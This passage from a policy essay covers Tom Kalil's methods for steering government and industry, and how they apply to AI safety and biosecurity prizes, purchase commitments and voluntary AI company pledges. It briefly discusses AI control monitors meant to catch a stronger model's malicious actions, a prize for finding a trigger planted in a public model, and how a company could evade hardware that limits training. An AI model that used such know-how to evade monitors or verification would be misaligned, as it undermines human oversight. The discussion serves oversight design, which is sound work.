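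Kalil's interviewer, Robert Wiblin, suspected that chief executives would be polite to the president and then go home and do what they had already planned. Kalil concedes the point for anything that would hurt shareholders, the same limit he set on the magic laptop. He says such aims need a law, just as governments require people to drive on the right-hand side of the road rather than asking them to volunteer.

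A commenter on a 2019 post about Kalil on the online forum LessWrong took the objection further, arguing that a moment of presidential attention works only if everyone can keep doing roughly what they normally do, under a shared banner. If what they normally do is the problem, or isn't good enough, then in the commenter's view a press conference and an executive order won't change it. The commenter added that coordinating other people is itself a plan that somebody has to carry out.

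Kalil's best counterexample concerns companies in the same region that were short of technical workers, whose jobs required some training but not a four-year degree. The companies were filling vacancies by poaching from each other. Kalil's team brought them together and suggested that they work with training providers to train more people. Kalil says the companies agreed that this made sense.

This would have been a real change in behaviour, so the commenter's claim is too strong. But each firm has a financial reason to break a promise like this. Suppose it costs a firm $10,000 to train a technician and $6,000 in extra pay to poach one. If every firm poaches, they bid up wages without adding any technicians to the region. They would all be better off training, but once the others are doing so, any one firm can save $4,000 by poaching. A meeting can get the firms to start training at the same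 time, but to keep them training, someone has to watch for cheating or share out the costs. Kalil doesn't say whether anyone did either, or how the training turned out.

100Kin10 lasted because it had its own organisation to do this kind of work, and money to support it. Rider University, for example, used a grant from one of the network's funding competitions to start a year-long training programme for people switching to teaching from other careers. A former dean told Bellwether that it would not have happened otherwise. This supports the commenter's second point, that coordination needs someone to carry it out. Convening can't solve a problem when the participants profit from the behaviour that needs to change, and Kalil and the commenter largely agree on this.

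### After the announcement

Kalil used to think of an announcement as the end of the job. He came to see it as "maybe a third of the way through", even when the president had signed an order or Congress had passed a law.

Some agencies took their instructions seriously, while others did as little as they thought they could get away with. Those agencies might never have liked the idea, or might have lacked the staff. Kalil recalls that Obama was keener on STEM education than his own Department of Education was. Late in an administration, an agency may also have received more presidential orders than it can carry out, and without further guidance it picks the easiest.

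Another of the team's mottos was "People never follow up." Kalil told Statecraft that the White House would hold a meeting and assume work was under way, when the person responsible had hit an obstacle and not mentioned it. An agency that heard from the White House only once might conclude that the matter wasn't a priority. Kalil therefore saved time at the end of each meeting to agree on the next step, told people they could call if they got stuck, and checked in if they didn't call.

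To test whether work will outlast an administration, Kalil imagines that all the president's appointees walk out the door and asks what happens the next day. Work is more likely to continue if career officials believe in it, as they did with nanotechnology, which agencies kept funding under four presidents. A law is harder to undo than a regulation, which a new administration can reverse with another regulation, as Trump's first administration did with much of Obama's environmental policy.

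The two grand challenges fared differently. By the time the first Trump administration announced SunShot's success, the Department of Energy had already set a new goal of 3 cents by 2030. But the administration had proposed cutting the department's solar programme by 66%, according to the environmental group NRDC's *Sunshot Target Achieved Three Years Early, But Clouds Linger*. For BRAIN, Congress passed a law in 2016 that guaranteed NIH's part of the initiative about $1.5 billion over ten years. Kalil says Congress almost never makes such guarantees. The guarantee ran out in 2026, and the Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute says the initiative's future is in doubt.

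## Using the tools for AI safety and biosecurity

Kalil spent little of his career on AI safety, but in 2019 Wiblin and Harris asked him how people worried about threats to humanity's survival should approach the US government. He suggested that a critical mass of AI researchers ask the government to double its spending on safety research, and say which lines of research it should fund and what they would cost. Not every researcher in the field would have to sign. Kalil thought expert opinion plus a champion inside government could make a real difference, as long as the proposal didn't cost tens of billions of dollars or clash badly with other values.

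Wiblin said people in his circle often held back from recommending policies for fear that they would backfire. Kalil told them to start with "no regrets" policies, a climate policy term for steps that make sense however the uncertainties turn out. His AI example was training more people who understand both the technology and policy. He also thought officials would find talk of machines improving themselves abstract, and that familiar failures would be easier to explain. For example, he said that when Britain's health service began judging hospitals on waiting times, ambulances drove patients around for longer.

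Kalil advised preparing for engineered pathogens through work that also helps against natural outbreaks, which officials already expect. During the Ebola epidemic, DARPA was developing a faster alternative to a new vaccine, which involved finding the antibodies that protected a survivor and giving other people the genetic instructions for making them. Kalil knew the White House was about to ask Congress for emergency money, and he got some for this project added to the request. He mainly hoped the project would help with later diseases, possibly including engineered ones. To get DARPA to do more work like this, he would send it a programme manager with convincing answers to the Heilmeier Catechism, the agency's standard questions for judging a research idea.

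The 2019 LessWrong post about Kalil concluded from the interview that anyone who got 15 minutes with the president to discuss existential risk would be wasting the president's time, because the field had no research projects that needed funding, no policies for the great powers to agree on, and no plan for AI companies to carry out together. One commenter found this strange, since the government could surely pay for scholarships or a research institute. Another replied that setting up a committee is a well-known way to kill a proposal.

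The post is out of date. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that in September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of six AI companies signed an accord with four specific steps. The week before, the United States and China had agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents. Safety researchers also want someone to build certain pieces of hardware. It is less clear that any of this would be enough. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic and a signatory, said that how to address the risks was "still under discussion".

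### Which AI safety problems suit a prize

In the July 2026 essay *AI safety prizes*, AI policy researcher Oscar Delaney sorts AI safety problems mainly by how easily a judge could recognise a solution. Delaney is most hopeful about devices for verifying how people use computing hardware. Engineers can specify the requirements in detail, and Delaney is confident that some of the devices would be useful. Cybersecurity is also promising, as are certain cryptographic proofs that could show what a data centre's chips were doing without revealing the data.

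Solutions to some problems in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, are also easy to check. The trading firm Jane Street and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel offered $50,000 for finding the hidden trigger they had planted in a public model. But the field's favored methods change fast, and a prize for a particular method could be irrelevant within a year. Delaney puts AI control, which tries to keep an untrustworthy model from doing harm, somewhere in the middle. In a contest, teams could build a monitor from a weak model to catch a stronger model's malicious actions, with a minimum success rate and a cap on computing power.

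Alignment means getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. Delaney doubts that anyone could write a technical test for whether alignment, or even a narrow part of it, has been solved. A panel of experts could award a billion-dollar prize once they were nearly certain it had been solved, but the useful steps along the way would earn nothing. Prizes suit policy research even less, because judging a policy idea can be harder than coming up with it.

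One reader suggested a prize that needs no test. Ten successive juries, one a year, would judge the same year, and each would award $10 million to whoever had most helped things go well in that year. Doing this for ten different years would take 100 awards, for a total of $1 billion. Later juries would know more about what had mattered, but researchers would have to guess what future juries would admire.

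Delaney also argues that prizes suit the new donors who have made money from AI. If their investments grow quickly, paying a prize later could cost them less than half as much as giving a grant now. Another reader objected that this works only if the donor expects higher returns than the contestants do. If everyone can double their money in a year, a donor can turn $1 million into a $2 million prize, but to a contestant, $2 million next year is worth the same as $1 million today, so the donor gains nothing by waiting.

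The objection is right, and the problem may be even worse for small teams, because a researcher who can't borrow cheaply will value a delayed payment even less. Delaney accepts that some innovators are too poor or too cautious to compete for a prize and suggests combining prizes with grants. The stronger reason to pay later is that the donor doesn't pay for failures.

### A purchase commitment, worked through

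Companies use much the same chips to train AI models and to run them for customers, which is called inference. If governments agreed to stop training more powerful models, each would want to know that the others' data centres were doing only inference. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has argued for retrofitting data centres with devices to ensure this. Delaney suggests an advance market commitment for a set number of these devices, or a prize for a working prototype, but leaves the specification, price and buyer open.

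The goal is for a data centre with the devices installed to be able to keep serving its customers but not train a frontier model. Inspectors should be able to confirm this without seeing the model or the customers' data.

The victory conditions might require that technicians can fit the device to existing servers, and that it slows inference by no more than 10% but makes training at least 100 times slower. The device should also withstand three months of attacks by a team with physical access, or at least show visible damage if they defeat it.

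The hard part is deciding what counts as training. In much of modern training, a model attempts a task many times, which is inference, and the developer then adjusts the model based on the results. A company could run the attempts in a restricted data centre, send the results elsewhere and make the adjustments there. Limiting the data that leaves the building wouldn't easily stop this, because answers to customers have to leave too. A device could therefore pass every test above and still not achieve the goal.

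Data-centre owners have no commercial reason to want a device that only restricts them. Until a government requires it, the buyer would have to be a donor or a government preparing for an agreement. Suppose a donor promises to buy 10,000 devices at $2,000 each, and half the price is profit, or $10 million in total. A developer with a one-in-five chance of success should spend no more than $2 million (0.2 × $10 million) on the attempt. That may be too little to develop secure hardware. A promise to buy also seems to work best when a product is nearly ready, as Gavi's vaccine was. A prototype prize with milestone payments would probably have to come first.

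**Judge.** An independent laboratory could measure the device's speed and cost. Security is harder to judge, because a device may remain unbroken only because nobody has seriously attacked it. The sponsor could pay attackers for each success. Rival governments would also want their own experts on the attacking team, since those governments need to be convinced that the device is secure.

### What the AI contests produced

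The AI Alignment Prize, which the writer Zvi Mowshowitz ran with two colleagues, was for good work on alignment in general, so it is a good test of what happens when a prize has no precise winning criterion. The first round, at the end of 2017, drew over 40 entries, and the organisers raised the prize money from a planned $5,000 to $15,000. The next three rounds drew 37, 12 and 10 entries, according to the LessWrong page *2017-2019 AI Alignment Prize*, and the four rounds paid out $60,000 in total. In *Announcement*, a post on the final round, Mowshowitz and his co-organiser Slepnev wrote that the prize had stimulated a lot of good work but that they were ending it because participation kept falling.

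It is unclear how much of that work the prize prompted. One commenter observed that all the winners seemed either to work on alignment full time or to have financial support that let them do so. One winner partly disagreed, having developed the winning idea on walks and in dull classes while doing other research. Another said the prize had probably caused an essay to be written, or at least to appear much sooner. But several people in the discussion thought the money mostly rewarded work that would have happened anyway. One suggested spending it on beginners instead, because they need small, steady rewards.

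A later contest offered more prize money for work on a narrower question, how to get a model to report what it knows, which is called eliciting latent knowledge. It drew 197 entries, about twice as many as all four rounds of the earlier prize combined, and paid $274,000 to 32 winners.

In 2023, Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety work, ran an essay contest to find arguments that could change its views on when transformative AI would arrive and how dangerous it would be. *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft, 2023) reports 135 entries and six prizes of $25,000 to $50,000. Schukraft acknowledged that a different panel could reasonably have chosen different winners, and later told a commenter that the winning essays, taken together, had not moved the judges' views very much. That is a weak result for a contest meant to change its sponsor's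 views, although it did find some well-argued challenges to them.

A much larger prize might not solve the problem. In 2022 a researcher at Rethink Priorities spent about 16 hours looking into an alignment prize of up to $1 billion. The researcher's middle estimate was that it would attract 175,000 hours of research, at about $5,700 an hour. If a $100 million prize attracted as much work, the cost would fall to about $570 an hour. These are rough guesses, based partly on the effort mathematicians have put into the million-dollar Millennium Prize problems. The main obstacle was finding a question worth the money that outsiders could answer.

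DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, which ran from 2023 to 2025, had a much clearer question. Teams had to build AI systems that could find and fix security flaws in widely used software without human help. DARPA (2024) put the total prize money at $29.5 million. Forty-two teams entered and seven reached the final.

*SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes how the final worked. Each system ran on its own for about 143 hours, with $85,000 of computing and $50,000 of credits for commercial AI models. The organisers had planted 63 flaws. An input that triggered a flaw earned up to 2 points and a working fix up to 6, because a fix saves a developer more time. Late submissions earned as little as half the points, and inaccurate teams lost part of their score. The security firm Theori would have come second without its accuracy penalty, which put it 8.7 points behind Trail of Bits, another security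 firm.

Team Atlanta, a group of university and Samsung researchers, won $4 million. The next two teams received $3 million and $1.5 million. The finalists found 54 of the planted flaws and fixed 43, at an average cost of about $152 per task, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). They had found only 37% of the planted flaws in the previous year's semifinal. The finalists also found real flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18 of these, and Zhang and colleagues, working later from the full competition data, counted 25.

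These results are impressive, but the automatic tests missed some bad fixes. When Zhang and colleagues ran two ordinary AI coding tools on the same flaws, experts rejected 38% to 46% of the fixes that had passed every automatic check. Some of the rejected fixes stopped the crash without removing its cause. Experts also rejected 16% to 21% of such fixes from the contest's more accurate systems. Reliability mattered more than ingenuity in the contest, and a system that applied standard methods without breaking down would have finished in the top three. Many of the analysts had competed in the contest or helped run it, which makes these criticisms more credible.

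DARPA planned for adoption after the award. All seven finalists agreed to release their systems as open-source software, and the organisers added $1.4 million for teams that put the technology into real use. Adoption is still difficult, because the systems ran on large computing clusters that a small developer can't afford. By early 2026 general-purpose models had also become very good at finding and repairing flaws, so some of the progress in this area would have come without a prize. Zhang and colleagues think the contest's methods will still be useful alongside these models.

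### What AI companies promised the White House

Prizes reward work that someone wants done, but presidents have mostly used convenings to get AI companies to restrain themselves. In July 2023 the Biden White House announced eight voluntary commitments from seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to have people attack their models to find dangerous abilities, to protect their models' weights (the learned parameters), and to report publicly on what their models could do.

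In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked whether the companies had kept their eight commitments. They split these into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had a programme to detect insider threats, and searched for answers in what each of the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. A company got a point only if its own documents showed it had done what it promised.

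The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83% and Apple lowest with 13%, although Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero.

A zero means the researchers found no public evidence, so a company with excellent but secret security would also score zero. Most of the commitments didn't require companies to publish anything. A high score doesn't show that the promise changed what a company did. The six top scorers all belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety group, and may already have been doing much of what they promised. Wang and colleagues recommended that future commitments be precise, fit each company's business, and let the public check the results.

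Nobody formally cancelled the 2023 commitments, even after Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI, but the White House never created a way to monitor them. The second Trump administration has since made its own voluntary arrangements. A June 2026 order invited companies to give security agencies early access to the models that are best at hacking. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) explains that the order gave the government no power to block a launch.

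The September accord that followed is formally called the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, agreed to adopt internal controls, hire outside auditors and have a committee of each company's board review the auditors' reports. Microsoft and Amazon, which signed the 2023 commitments, are not among the six. Rugaber and colleagues noted that the companies were already taking some of these steps or had already promised to.

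The accord had no deadlines at first. In October, Trump put the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission in charge of a "Super Intelligence Force" on AI (Ruberry 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). After meeting the task force, the companies accepted deadlines, which the White House published on December 3. They must each hire an auditor and form a team to monitor model safety by December 31, and have minimum standards for their controls by January 31, 2027. Kalil thought governments neglect this kind of follow-up.

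These promises are easier to check than the 2023 ones, since outsiders can see whether a company has hired an auditor by a certain date. But the companies choose and pay the auditors, and the standards are internal. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the pledges are still voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish. If an auditor recommends a delay that would let a company's rivals catch up, the accord gives the company little reason to comply. Trump calls the accord "morally binding", though its text allows that laws may make sense later.

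A coalition can also form to fund research. Britain's AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with more than £15 million and partners that included Schmidt Sciences, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic. It offers researchers grants of up to £1 million, and some also get computing power from Amazon. Partners don't have to accept limits on their own conduct, which makes the coalition much easier to join. Grants also suit open-ended research like alignment better than prizes do.

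### Protective suits, diagnostic tests and dangerous research

Some of the clearest successes are in biosecurity. During the Ebola epidemic of 2014, health workers in West Africa were overheating in their protective suits and risked infecting themselves when they took them off. The US Agency for International Development ran an open competition for better designs. One of the winners was a team led by Johns Hopkins University. Its suit was cooler and had a zip at the back, so the wearer could take it off in fewer steps. In 2015 the chemical company DuPont agreed to bring the design to market, a next step that many prize winners lack.

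Kalil also worries about antibiotic resistance, and told Wiblin and Harris that a British report had put its long-term cost at $100 trillion. In 2016 the National Institutes of Health and the federal agency that buys medical countermeasures offered $20 million for a rapid test that would help doctors avoid prescribing the wrong antibiotics. They gave $1 million to promising teams along the way, and in 2020 awarded the other $19 million to Visby Medical, a California company, for a portable test that takes less than half an hour. It detects gonorrhoea and shows whether a common antibiotic will work against that strain. Because the test covers only one infection and one drug, it addresses a small part of the resistance problem.

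A purchase commitment could work for protective equipment too. Hospitals buy few reusable respirators in a normal year, but in an emergency everyone wants them at once. A government could promise to buy a million that met published standards for filtration, fit and comfort over a full shift. The respirators would be useful in a bad flu season as well as after an attack, which is the double benefit Kalil looks for.

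Public contests are a much worse way to pay for research that involves dangerous organisms. A sponsor can test a suit with harmless dye and publish every design, and losing teams waste only time and money. With a pathogen, an attacker might learn what to aim for from the rules and how to do it from the entries. Each extra team also adds risk. If 26 laboratories, as many as entered the Ansari X Prize, each had a 1% chance of a serious accident, the chance of at least one would be about 23% (1 − 0.99²⁶). Delaney also advises against public prizes in sensitive areas. A private grant to one well-supervised laboratory avoids most of these problems.

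For some research, the safest decision is not to fund it. In December 2024 a group of scientists warned in *Science* about mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image versions of the molecules in ordinary life. Immune systems might fail to recognise them, and an escaped strain could spread widely among people, animals and plants. In 2025 Renaissance Philanthropy, Kalil's organisation, said it would not fund work towards creating them.
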